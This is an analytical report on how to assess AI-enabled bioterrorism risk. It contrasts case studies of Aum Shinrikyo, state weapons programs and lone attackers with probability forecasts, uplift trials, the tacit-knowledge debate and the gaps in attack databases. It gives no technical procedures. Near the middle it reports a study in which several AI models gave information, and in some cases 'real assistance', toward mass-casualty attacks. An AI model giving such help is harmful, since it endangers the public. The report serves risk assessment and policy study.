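# Case Studies and Probability Forecasts in Assessing AI-Enabled Bioterrorism

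## What is being assessed, and two ways of assessing it

Bioterrorism is the deliberate use of a disease-causing organism, or of a toxin from a living thing, by people not acting for a state. It is AI-enabled if an AI system materially helped the attacker. No AI-enabled attack had happened by February 2026, according to *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article by the AI news site Transformer that draws on interviews with several specialists. Anyone assessing the risk therefore has to use indirect evidence. Biosecurity scholars mostly use interviews and the histories of past attackers and state weapons programs. AI-safety analysts mostly use trends in what AI systems can do, explicit probabilities and expected numbers of deaths.

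Writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), the terrorism journal published at West Point, the national security analyst Peter Bergen describes the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich's interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram. The group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. That is AI-enabled terrorism, but it falls outside the definition because none of it involved biological weapons. The word "materially" in the definition also excludes trivial help from AI, such as a chatbot correcting the grammar of a poisoner's threatening letter.

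Two kinds of AI tool come up in this debate. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gather and explain knowledge. Biological design tools do narrower technical work, such as predicting the shape of a protein. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports on a roundtable of more than 50 experts. Several thought that LLMs can lower barriers for a wide range of users, while others worried that design tools extend what already skilled people can do. Design tools are currently hard for non-specialists to use. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a protein in a public database of predictions and could do little with the result. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that he expects AI agents to run such tools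 for users within a few years and explain the output in ordinary language.

### Which attack, and by whom

People who disagree about the size of the risk often have different attacks in mind. A small poisoning harms the few people who swallow or touch the substance. The Rajneeshee cult carried out one in the United States in 1984, and Bergen lists several would-be attackers since 2001 who tried to make the toxin ricin but never used it. A non-contagious mass attack uses something like anthrax, which does not normally spread between people, so the number of victims depends on how many people the attacker exposes. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. In an epidemic, victims infect others, so the harm can spread beyond the people the attacker exposed. The forecasts of hundreds of thousands or millions of deaths concern epidemics.

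The phrase "weapon of mass destruction" hides these differences. A 2018 article from NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher, warns against treating every chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon as a weapon of mass destruction. It concluded that a true weapon of mass destruction was beyond terrorists' reach in all but a few scenarios, though new technology could change that.

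Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, sorts potential attackers by skill and money. The lowest level is one to five people with no more than an undergraduate degree, a basic home setup and a budget between $10,000 and $1 million. The next is one to five people with relevant doctorates, who may have no more money but may have access to a university laboratory. Organized groups rank above them, with up to tens of specialists and as much as $100 million. The highest level is world-class teams that probably have a state behind them and can spend billions. This report does not count a state's own attack as terrorism, but state programs are still useful evidence because they show what people with far more money and staff found difficult.

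Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy organization GovAI, studies epidemics started by a lone actor. "Lone" covers up to five people who take no direction from a state or a terrorist organization, and "epidemic" means more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years from a transmissible disease. The 2001 anthrax letters did not cause an epidemic in this sense, although their suspected sender, the government scientist Bruce Ivins, fits the definition of a lone actor. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists about a "human-caused epidemic" with more than 100,000 deaths. This definition requires more deaths but allows more causes, since a larger group, a state or a laboratory accident can also start an epidemic. A probability for one of these events therefore can't be used as a probability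 for the other.

### Two standards of evidence

Scholars who work from cases try to explain why a particular attempt went as it did, for example why a group with money and trained staff failed. They reconstruct who took part, what those people knew, how they worked together and where the effort broke down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University is among the best-known of these scholars. Her interview with the podcast Hear This Idea, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, focuses on the organizational problems and missing skills that have held back both states and terrorists.

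Forecasters and risk modellers quantify risk by estimating the probability of a specified event within a given period and multiplying it by the harm the event would cause. When records are scarce, they use expert elicitation, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes as formal methods for drawing out specialists' judgments and combining them into probabilities.

The argument for case studies is that biological attacks are too rare to learn much from counting them, while the details of each one provide information that a count leaves out. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that there have been "less than a couple dozen" biological attacks in history, whereas analysts of cyberattacks have a huge sample of successes and failures.

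Even the count of past attacks depends on which cases are included. A base rate is how often an event has happened, per year or per person, in a chosen set of past cases. Batalis's count of a couple of dozen includes attacks of every size, while *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) puts the base rate of attempted, sophisticated modern bioattacks at "effectively zero". The two claims are compatible because they concern different sets of cases. An event with no recorded cases can still have a probability above zero, since one that happens on average once in 300 years will usually be missing from a 50-year record.

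Numerical forecasts are useful too, because an AI company must decide whether to release a model and how much to spend on safeguards, and it can't work out how much is enough from "the barriers are high." Some companies already have numerical thresholds in their policies. Righetti notes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as $100 billion in damage, a threshold that can't be compared with a narrative. He also thinks that people can use numbers to find which premise they disagree on. Two experts who both call an attack "unlikely" may have probability estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred without knowing it.

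A numerical forecast can look more reliable than it is, though. Forecasters who predict a 70% chance of rain can soon score their forecast against the weather. Nobody can score a forecast of a biological catastrophe that way, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* lists calibration against real outcomes as an unsolved problem. Righetti himself wants both qualitative studies, to supply detail, and quantitative models, to show how uncertain the overall assessment is.

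### Expected deaths

The basic calculation of the quantitative approach takes one line:

expected deaths per year = probability of the event in a year × deaths if it happens

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. Since 0.3% is 0.003, the sum is

0.003 × 100,000 = 300 expected deaths per year.

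A 0.3% annual probability implies at least 300 expected deaths a year, because an epidemic must kill at least 100,000 people to count. If such epidemics killed a million people on average, the same probability would imply 3,000 expected deaths a year. Analysts who agree on the probability can therefore still differ by a factor of ten in their estimates of the risk.

The 300 deaths a year are an average over possible outcomes. At a yearly probability of 0.3%, about 997 years in 1,000 would have no such epidemic, and the other three would each have one. If that probability stays the same, the chance of at least one epidemic within a decade is about 3%. Some readers will feel that a small chance of 100,000 deaths is worse than 300 certain deaths, because a catastrophe can also cause hospitals and governments to fail. The calculation leaves out that damage unless the analyst adds it.

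A regulator could compare an estimate of expected deaths with the price of a safeguard by putting a dollar value on each death. Righetti treats 12,000 expected deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, or some $8 million each. At that rate, 300 expected deaths a year are equivalent to about $2.5 billion a year.

AI's share of the expected deaths is the difference between the total with the tool in the world and the total without it. The figure of 300 is only one such total, so it doesn't isolate AI's share. If a new system doubled the yearly chance from 0.3% to 0.6%, it would add at least 300 expected deaths, but if it left the chance unchanged, it would add none, however well it answered biology questions.

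### Uplift and tacit knowledge

Analysts use "uplift" to mean the increase in a person's success at a task due to AI, compared with what the same person could do with other tools, such as the internet. A chatbot that repeats what a search engine finds in a minute therefore gives almost no uplift. In one trial, which the nonprofit Active Site published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with either an LLM from mid-2025 or the internet alone. Transformer reports that only 5–7% in either group finished the three core tasks, and that the LLM made no significant difference. Even a large difference would have shown uplift only in laboratory work. Estimating uplift in attacks from such a result requires further assumptions about who wants to attack and what other obstacles they face.

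Many biosecurity scholars doubt that reading can supply what an attacker lacks, because some of it is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and by working beside others, and which written instructions do not fully convey. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, gives the examples of muscle memory and sense memory in delicate laboratory procedures. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article in a Georgetown journal, extends the point from individual skill to the whole program. It argues that assessments of AI overrate explicit knowledge and underrate both tacit skill and the work of joining a program's stages together.

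However, in 2025 the nonprofit SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting problems meant to probe this hands-on knowledge, and OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the expert virologists. Jasper Götting, who worked on the test, came to suspect that people call such knowledge "tacit" partly because humans, unlike LLMs, need years of experience to retain so many scattered facts. If he is right, some of what scholars have classed as skill is actually information. But the test was written, so it measured the ability to diagnose failed experiments and not the manual skill needed to carry them out.

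Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and argue that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. Part of their evidence is a case study of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, so sceptics are not the only ones who use case studies. But because making explosives is chemistry, this example does not answer the objection about living organisms.

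### One fact, two readings

Well-funded attackers have failed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and plenty of money, but its 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed only 13 or 14 people, depending on the count. The Islamic State taxed a population larger than New York City's and, according to Bergen, produced only weak mustard gas and crude chlorine bombs. Both examples involve chemical weapons, so they are only indirect evidence about biological ones. Bergen draws the usual conclusion that the barriers to entry were very high, then asks whether AI and synthetic biology will now lower them.

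Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects the barriers to last. According to George Mason University's (2024) summary of her view, the obstacle is knowledge, and new tools, including AI, do not remove it because they create problems that take new expertise to solve. On this reading, the past failures are also reassuring about the future, since access to a chatbot is unlikely to be enough where money and degrees were not.

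Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, sees the same cult as a warning. In an essay quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI*, he fears that AI will give a "disturbed loner" the abilities of a PhD virologist. If lack of ability has kept the death toll down, then anything that supplies that ability matters enormously, and a long record of failure only shows how much harm the lack of ability was preventing.

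Part of this disagreement is only apparent. Suppose that an attack must clear three independent hurdles and that one attempt in ten clears each. One attempt in 1,000 then succeeds. An AI system that removes one hurdle raises this to one in 100. A scholar who says that almost all attempts will still fail and an analyst who says that the risk per attempt has risen tenfold would both be right. Their real disagreement is about the facts of whether AI removes any hurdle at all, whether it removes several at once, and whether it also draws in people who would not otherwise have tried.

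That last matter is motive. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. "Having the skill set doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon," Batalis told Transformer. Those who do want to kill have easier means. Bergen points out that Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot 49 people dead in Orlando in 2016, about ten times as many as Ivins killed with anthrax. This counts against the idea that many would-be attackers lack only instruction. It does not fully answer Amodei, who worries that AI could give people who want to kill the skills they have so far lacked.

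Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled virologist with an AI assistant, than about novices. Hailey Wingo, of the verification research group VERTIC, thought help with planning an attack might be a bigger near-term risk than help with designing a weapon. David Manheim, who founded a nonprofit concerned with humanity's long-term survival, said that most of what should be done to reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI.

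The months since have added some reason for concern. Bergen cites a July 2026 study in which the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism put questions about weapons of mass destruction to 27 AI models; 15 returned information beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave "real assistance" towards a mass-casualty attack. Nobody tried to carry out the models' answers, so the study did not settle the question Batalis raised with Transformer, whether a lack of knowledge or something else has been stopping people.

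## Case studies of attackers and state weapons programs

Researchers use case studies to investigate whether particular would-be attackers were stopped by a lack of knowledge or by something else. They list the stages the attackers had to complete, work out how far they got, and look for what held them up. A single case can mislead because a failure at an early stage leaves the later ones untested.

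Comparing cases helps analysts rule out explanations. If two programs had similar money and equipment but only one produced a weapon, money and equipment can't explain the difference, so the analyst looks at the staff, the management or the effects of secrecy. Sometimes the analyst can compare two efforts by a single group that tried two kinds of weapon under the same leader.

### Aum Shinrikyo

*Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* (Bleek) describes the Japanese cult's biological program as the most extensive known by any non-state group. Japanese investigators had focused on the cult's chemical weapons, because those had killed people. The biological program remained obscure until Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a multi-year study of it. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) drew on interviews with senior cult members, some of them on death row, and a second edition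 (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) added new analysis.

By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological work had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine before starting doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a physician. Between 1990 and 1993 the group worked seriously on two biological agents and repeatedly released the resulting material in and around Tokyo. No one is known to have fallen ill, including the cult members who accidentally exposed themselves.

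Bleek calls this failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. He thinks Aum probably never possessed a harmful form of either agent. Even if it had, he expects its members would have struggled to produce more, would almost certainly have exposed themselves and would have harmed few outsiders. An AI adviser that only helped Aum get a harmful form of either agent would therefore probably not have changed the outcome. But since the cult probably never got past that first problem, its history is weak evidence of how hard the later ones would be for a competent group.

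Aum was often incompetent. Several members visited the archive of the inventor Nikola Tesla to research earthquake machines, and the cult bought land in Australia hoping to find uranium. When police arrested three leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the others expected a raid and dismantled their weapons facilities. Bleek concludes that bungling explains about as much of Aum's failure as the inherent difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group may make fewer mistakes.

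Aum killed people with chemical weapons but not with biological ones, although both efforts had the same leader, the same money and the same need for secrecy. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, an article from the late 1990s, counts three releases of the nerve agent sarin within about a year. In the first, the attackers' equipment malfunctioned and contaminated them. The second killed seven people in the town of Matsumoto, and the third was the attack on the Tokyo subway. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig's explanation that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe.

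The comparison is good evidence that biology was harder for Aum, but weaker evidence that it is harder for everyone. The man in charge had trained on viruses, while the program depended on bacteria. A group with an experienced bacteriologist might have done better, so the comparison doesn't show how much of Aum's difficulty came from the subject and how much from its staff.

### Other attackers

The Rajneeshees, the cult that spread salmonella in Oregon in 1984, made hundreds of people ill with a far cruder effort than Aum's. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley left them out of her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), and a reviewer suggested that she might have included them. She replied in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of the book, that in the book she counts a weapon as effective only if it can cause mass casualties, and that the Rajneeshees had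 aimed at localized contamination. A reader who commented on Olvera's essay argued instead that Aum was freakishly incompetent and that the quieter, more methodical Rajneeshees are a better guide to what attackers can do. Both positions are reasonable, since the Rajneeshees show that a small poisoning needs little skill, but their success is almost no evidence of whether a similar group could start an epidemic.

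If the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, the anthrax letters of 2001 came from inside a government laboratory. Ivins already had the training and facilities that Aum lacked, so the case fits the view that skill is what matters. It fits less well with the claim that nobody can succeed without a team, because Ivins apparently needed no accomplices. However, his employer had supplied decades of practice and a working laboratory, and the letters killed five people, well short of mass casualties.

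Al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons is better documented than its ability to make them. Computer files seized from the group recorded attempts to develop them. Its deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that the group had taken up the idea because its enemies kept saying how easily such weapons could be made. Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, came to suspect that American officials were exaggerating this ease to lure groups like his into wasting their time. Al-Qaeda lost its Afghan base in late 2001, so it is unclear whether the project would have failed if left alone. The case is more useful as evidence about motive, particularly that public warnings can create interest where there had been little.

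### State programs

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book argues that the main obstacle to making biological weapons is acquiring knowledge, passing it on and organizing people to use it. By her count, only the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded, and both got much less than their spending would suggest. Many officials have nonetheless concluded that biological weapons must be easy to make, because most equipment for biological work has civilian uses and is on sale, whereas nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to get.

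She tests this on five programs. The entries below come from Eden and colleagues, from Bleek and from her interview with Hear This Idea.

| Program | Resources | Organization | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Almost three decades of work; scientists from leading universities | Repeated reorganizations, poor coordination, low political priority | Tested weapons that did not suit the military |
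| Soviet Union | A 20-year head start on the US and far more money and staff in later decades | Central planning, secrecy, political interference, faked results | Several weapons, but none from genetically engineered agents, by her account |
| Iraq | State funding and some capable scientists at the start | Loyalists replaced specialists; violent interference from above | No working weapon |
| South Africa | State funding | Almost no oversight; the director diverted resources for personal gain | Assassination weapons, but none for mass casualties |
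| Aum Shinrikyo | Millions of dollars and a large membership | Loyal inner circle, abrupt changes of plan, fear of the police | No known human casualties from biological agents |

The two largest programs, the Soviet and the American, are the most useful to compare. The Soviet Union started about 20 years earlier, yet Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that the Americans had achieved about as much by the 1960s. The Soviet government then greatly expanded its program but, by her account, still failed to get what it most wanted. The American scientists came from places such as Harvard and MIT but had no weapons experience, and they told her that they needed about two decades to understand their agents well enough. The American program also had no one like General Leslie Groves, who protected the Manhattan Project's political support and kept its sponsors informed of what the scientists could do.

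Equipment did not predict results either. In her clearest example, Iraq and Libya bought centrifuges for enriching uranium, and foreign governments assumed both countries could now enrich it. Inspectors later found the machines still in their delivery crates, because neither country had people who could use them or make the missing parts.

Her explanation relies heavily on secrecy. A covert program has to keep its members from talking, so its managers divide it into compartments, and a scientist with a problem may never learn that a colleague elsewhere has solved it. Managers also appoint people they trust not to defect. South Africa put a dentist in charge of one facility because he was loyal to the program's director. When the interviewer at Hear This Idea asked whether these programs just had bad managers and a better one might succeed, she answered that the need for secrecy pushes any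 covert program towards choosing loyalty over competence. If she is right, a future terrorist group would face the same pressure however talented its leader. The argument is weaker for someone working alone, who has no colleagues to distrust but must supply every skill the project needs.

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who studies nuclear programs, objected in a review that the book's main text never defines success. Armies want weapons that they can aim, store and use near their own troops. A terrorist may not want any of these features, so a program that fell short of military requirements could still have been extremely dangerous. Hymans pointed to the accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979, which he thought might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the city. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that a footnote defines success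 as the ability to cause mass casualties, and that the material at Sverdlovsk was still under development and so was not yet a weapon.

Hymans has the stronger argument about terrorism, because a weapons program can harm people downwind even if development is incomplete. But his example doesn't suggest that the task would be easy for a small group, because the danger at Sverdlovsk came from an industrial plant that only a state could have built.

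The other weakness is that five cases are too few to test so many explanations. The book names three influences inside a program (organization, management style and social setting) and five outside it (foreign help, the capacity to absorb that help, political priority, economic conditions and location). With eight possible causes and only five outcomes, more than one explanation will fit. Hymans, for example, suggested that Soviet scientists achieved more than Iraqi ones because their program was too large and fragmented for political leaders to control them closely. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that South Africa's scientists had complete freedom and accomplished little. This shows that freedom isn't enough, but it might still help when scientists are capable and honest.

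Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, asked for a table comparing all five cases on every variable. She thought a table would oversimplify, because the causes act in combination. She may well be right, but if so, nobody can tell from these cases how much better any program would have done with one of its problems removed.

Aum is the only terrorist group among the five, and she concedes that it operated more like a state than most such groups do. It had years of stability and its own premises. Groups that move constantly or are fighting a war may face obstacles that the book doesn't cover. Philip Egert, also a reviewer, suggested that such groups would often prefer a cheaper weapon that works on a known date.

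### Tacit knowledge

The scientists in these programs found tacit knowledge the hardest thing to transfer between sites. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's recent restatement of her argument, gives a Soviet example. One institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff couldn't produce the weapon until some of its designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the local equipment, conditions and skills then took three more years, and the result differed from the original. The staff were trained and had state funding, complete documents and the designers' full cooperation, so a shortage of instructions doesn't explain their initial failure. This makes the case stronger evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge than Aum's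 failure.

Kathleen Vogel, who worked with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on interviews with former weapons scientists, had reached a similar view in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). She argued that analysts look at weapons through a "technological frame", counting materials and techniques but ignoring the social conditions that make techniques work. She studied a New York laboratory that had synthesized poliovirus in the early 2000s. A researcher from Belgium spent about a year there learning a single preparatory task. He mastered it but couldn't repeat it after he went home, and nobody was certain why.

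*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative* distinguishes such knowledge by who holds it. Some belongs to one person, who may not be aware of having it. Some belongs to a team and largely disappears when the team breaks up, and some lies in an organization's work habits. Egert mentions that Aum lost know-how this way when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji. On this account, no individual can have all of it, so an AI system that made one person better informed would still leave that person without the knowledge that teams and organizations hold.

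But "tacit" covers two kinds of knowledge, a distinction Ben Ouagrham-Gormley borrows from the sociologist Harry Collins. People could put the first kind into words but haven't, often because they don't realize that a detail matters until they work beside a newcomer. They can't put the second kind into words at all. An AI system trained on enough laboratory discussion might supply much of the first kind. The cases rarely show which kind was missing. The visit to Stepnogorsk, for example, would have been necessary either way.

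### A self-taught chemist

Brent and McKelvey, writing for the research organization RAND, counter one set of cases with another that includes Anders Breivik, a Norwegian extremist who built a bomb in 2011. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their paper, reports that Breivik had no formal scientific training and learned mostly from online sources. Without hands-on teaching, he had to choose among alternatives, deal with unexpected failures and join the parts of the project together. He also kept notes that served as guidance for others.

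Breivik is a counterexample to one version of the tacit-knowledge argument, the claim that untrained people can't complete long and delicate technical work from written sources. He also had no team, which counts against the claim that every project with many stages needs one. He was unusual, but that doesn't matter here because a single counterexample refutes a universal claim.

Brent and McKelvey assert that Breivik's chemistry was easily more complex than the laboratory operations used with animal viruses, so a person who could do the one could presumably do the other. But complexity isn't the only thing that makes work hard. A chemical procedure can have many steps and still behave much the same way each time. Olvera points out that a trace of contamination in chemistry is usually negligible, while a stray organism in a biological culture multiplies and can ruin it. A novice may not find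 out what went wrong for weeks, if ever. Breivik learned by trial and error, and people learn much less that way when they can't see the cause of each error.

Aum's record supports the same conclusion, since its members made chemical weapons but failed to make biological ones. Breivik's case does too, though he may simply have preferred explosives. Brent and McKelvey use him to show that biology is within reach. Bleek notes that his manifesto advocated biological weapons, particularly anthrax, but no evidence has emerged that he obtained the bacterium or the means to use it.

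Brent and McKelvey also offer evidence that doesn't depend on chemistry. They divide tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and ask whether an AI model could describe each one in words. They judged that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance in conversations about recovering live poliovirus. Vogel had studied work on the same virus and found that a trained researcher couldn't repeat one task at home. The two findings are compatible because Brent and McKelvey assessed whether the instructions were right, while Vogel's researcher had trouble even after a year of good instruction.

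The disagreement is partly about definitions. If knowledge stops being tacit once someone writes it down, every improvement in AI guidance reduces the amount of tacit knowledge. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative* objects that this definition leaves out knowledge that can't be written down. It also argues that novices can't recognize mistakes in AI-generated instructions, and that even flawless instructions don't give them the skill to carry them out. Experiments in which novices try to follow AI guidance can test these claims much better than another historical case can. The Active Site trial was one such experiment, and it found no significant benefit from a mid-2025 model.

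### Old programs and modern laboratories

Most of the evidence about states comes from programs that ended decades ago. The United States closed its program in 1969, and the Soviet one lasted until the early 1990s. Biologists now buy kits for procedures they once had to work out themselves, and they can edit genes with tools that those programs lacked. Lynn Eden, who introduced the roundtable on *Barriers to Bioweapons*, asked whether the book's conclusions would hold for CRISPR gene editing, and how anyone would know.

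Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that they mostly will, and she gave Hear This Idea examples of the new problems that tools create. Scientists ask one another online for help with kits, but often find that a colleague's solution doesn't work in their own laboratory. A former student of hers studied the machines that biologists use to copy DNA and found that they automate only one step, leaving people to sort out the difficulties. She also points to a long run of false alarms since the 1980s, with officials and commentators saying that each new technique would let untrained people make biological weapons. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that, after Aum and the 2001 attacks, several prominent Americans predicted a mass-casualty attack with unconventional weapons within five or ten years.

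The false alarms justify some scepticism about the next alarm, but they don't prove that every future alarm will be false. Kits can also matter without working perfectly. If they halve the time an experienced biologist needs for a procedure, they lower the barrier for that biologist, even if they don't help a beginner. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself allows that AI may help experts diagnose problems, and she doesn't rule out that someone will use it to make a biological weapon. When her interviewer suggested that her argument might really be about delay, with people slowly learning to use each new tool, she didn't dispute this directly, but replied that the effect of any tool depends on who uses it and where.

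The failure of Soviet genetic engineering also offers limited reassurance. She cites it as evidence that advanced techniques do not readily yield new weapons, but Montgomery observed that a program with so many managerial problems is a poor test of the techniques. Its scientists had to contend with political interference, fragmented teams and faked results, and might have failed with any technology.

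Some findings from the cases therefore stay relevant longer than others. The finding that secrecy keeps colleagues from sharing what they know depends little on 1980s equipment, and it should still apply to a covert group today. A finding that one procedure took years to learn may already be out of date if a company now sells a reliable service that performs it. Automation could make more of the findings obsolete. Olvera reports that even the most sceptical biosecurity experts she interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to eventually make expertise easier to transfer. Today's automated laboratories are purpose-built, and specialists have to recalibrate them for each new task. Without those limits, a single attacker might need fewer skills and no colleagues, which would reduce both of the main obstacles in *Barriers to Bioweapons*.

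### From a few cases to a general claim

The case studies establish that particular programs faced a barrier, and the better studies show how it worked. At Stepnogorsk, production began after the designers arrived and the staff had adapted the process, so an analyst can see what had been missing. Understanding how the barrier worked also helps an analyst decide what to look for in a new technology. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative* recommends asking which stage of development a tool affects, whether it helps with the later stages, what new problems it creates and what expertise its user needs. These questions are more useful than asking whether a chatbot can answer a virology exam.

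Case studies can't establish how often attackers would fail. Of the five programs Ben Ouagrham-Gormley examines, three never produced a mass-casualty weapon: Iraq's, South Africa's and Aum's. We can generously assume that these were independent attempts with the same chance of success, and that nobody picked them because of how they ended. If that chance were 60%, all three would still fail about 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064). Three failures are therefore only moderately strong evidence even against the view that such programs usually succeed. People find the details of how each program failed persuasive, but converting those details into a percentage requires further assumptions. Attempts that left no public record make the failure rate even harder to estimate.

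Case studies also cannot establish how long a barrier will last. Montgomery wondered whether governments should let hostile groups waste their efforts on biological weapons if the weapons are so hard to make. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley firmly rejected the idea, writing that biological weapons are feasible and that "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another."

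## What the public record of attempts leaves out

A handful of case studies can't show how often attackers fail, so analysts also use catalogues that list every attempt the compilers could find. Using one such database, Righetti counts 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, of which 263 succeeded. For biological agents, he counts 130 attempts and 26 successes, or 20%. These numbers depend on what terrorists did, which attempts became public and what the compilers chose to count.

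### How compilers build the record

*Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, by Seth Carus of the US National Defense University, is one of the standard catalogues of the illicit use of biological agents since 1900, by ordinary criminals as well as terrorists. Righetti takes from the 2001 edition 14 twentieth-century cases of terrorists who were interested in a biological weapon. Eight of them acquired one, a rate of 57%. That is almost three times the rate he gets from the database, and he thinks it is too high. It is also unstable because there are so few cases. If new evidence showed that two of the eight had never had the agent, the rate would fall to 43%.

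New evidence sometimes overturns old cases. For *Toxic Terror* (2000), the chemical and biological weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker asked contributors to reinvestigate a dozen frequently cited incidents. They went back to court records and people involved, and found that some incidents had little or no support. One was the alleged use of cyanide in the 1993 World Trade Center bomb. The judge had made the claim when he sentenced the bombers, and later authors repeated it.

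The largest databases come from the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a research center at the University of Maryland. According to START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021), its general database lists more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. Most were bombings and shootings. Righetti warns that plots foiled by police or abandoned by attackers may be missing.

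START's Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database does include such plots. START created its specialist databases because it thought most earlier ones were too inclusive, did little to check whether an event had happened and treated all sources as equally reliable. According to Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci's (2014) preview of the first version, the database covers only people with an ideological motive and leaves out those with criminal or personal motives. The compilers use only public sources, such as newspaper reports, and not restricted government material or interviews with investigators.

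Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes the current version, along with a newer database of criminal cases.

| Catalogue | What it includes | All events | Biological events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carus, as Righetti cites him | Terrorists interested in biological weapons, twentieth century | 14 | 14, of whom 8 acquired an agent |
| Global Terrorism Database | Terrorist attacks of every kind since 1970 | More than 200,000 | A tiny share |
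| Violent Non-State Actor database | Ideological CBRN plots and attacks, 1990–2024 | 593, including 284 attacks or attempted attacks | About 132, including 28 attacks or attempted attacks |
| Criminal database | Criminal CBRN plots and attacks, mostly 2014–2023 | 71, including 48 attacks or attempted attacks | About 29, including 9 attacks or attempted attacks |

Righetti probably counted everyone who attempted an attack as having successfully obtained a weapon. His 263 successes, 26 of them biological, come from a slightly earlier version of Binder's figures and are close to Binder's 284 attacks or attempted attacks, 28 of them biological. The mistake is easy to make, because one of Binder's tables gives attacks as a share of all events under the heading "success %".

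Obtaining a weapon is different from attempting an attack. Someone arrested with a toxin they have made but not used has obtained a weapon without attacking, whereas Aum Shinrikyo repeatedly released material that was probably harmless. The 20% is therefore not the chance that a would-be bioterrorist obtains a working agent. That chance could be higher or lower, and nobody can tell which without going back through the cases.

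The database also counts events, not attackers. In 1998 the Chinese government reported 22 events by a single group, nearly all of the 24 recorded for China in 35 years. An analyst who treated them as 22 independent decisions would badly overestimate how many people chose to attack.

The "biological" category is also broad. About half of its events involved toxins, which can't spread from person to person, and every biological attack or attempt since 2011 has used a toxin. This is partly why tallies differ so much. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters, and adds a few incidents that killed nobody. Her count is compatible with Binder's 28, since most attempts kill no one and one group can make several.

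### Attempts that never become public

The public record can miss people who try to make a weapon, fail and tell nobody, as well as those who give up early. Binder's team knows of 32 abandoned CBRN plots. In 12 of them, the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack. In 2016, for example, a couple living in Britain dropped a plan to use ricin and turned to a homemade bomb. Binder thinks many successful bombers may have first considered a CBRN weapon, though this is unproven. Police investigating a bombing have little reason to look for other weapons the bomber considered but didn't pursue.

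Police may also stop a plot without publicizing it. Righetti cites an FBI report saying that state and local agencies in the United States don't have to report ideologically motivated crimes they handle themselves. Other plots become public years later. Binder's team searched back to 2000 for events it had missed, so the count for a past year can still rise. The database shows a general decline since about 2000, with no more than ten events in any year since 2017. Some of the recent decline may disappear as more cases become public.

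The number of recorded plots also depends on how hard the police look for them. Binder notes that surges and declines in foiled and abandoned plots seem to follow changes in enforcement. A government that doubled its counterterrorism staff might uncover more plots even if no more people were plotting.

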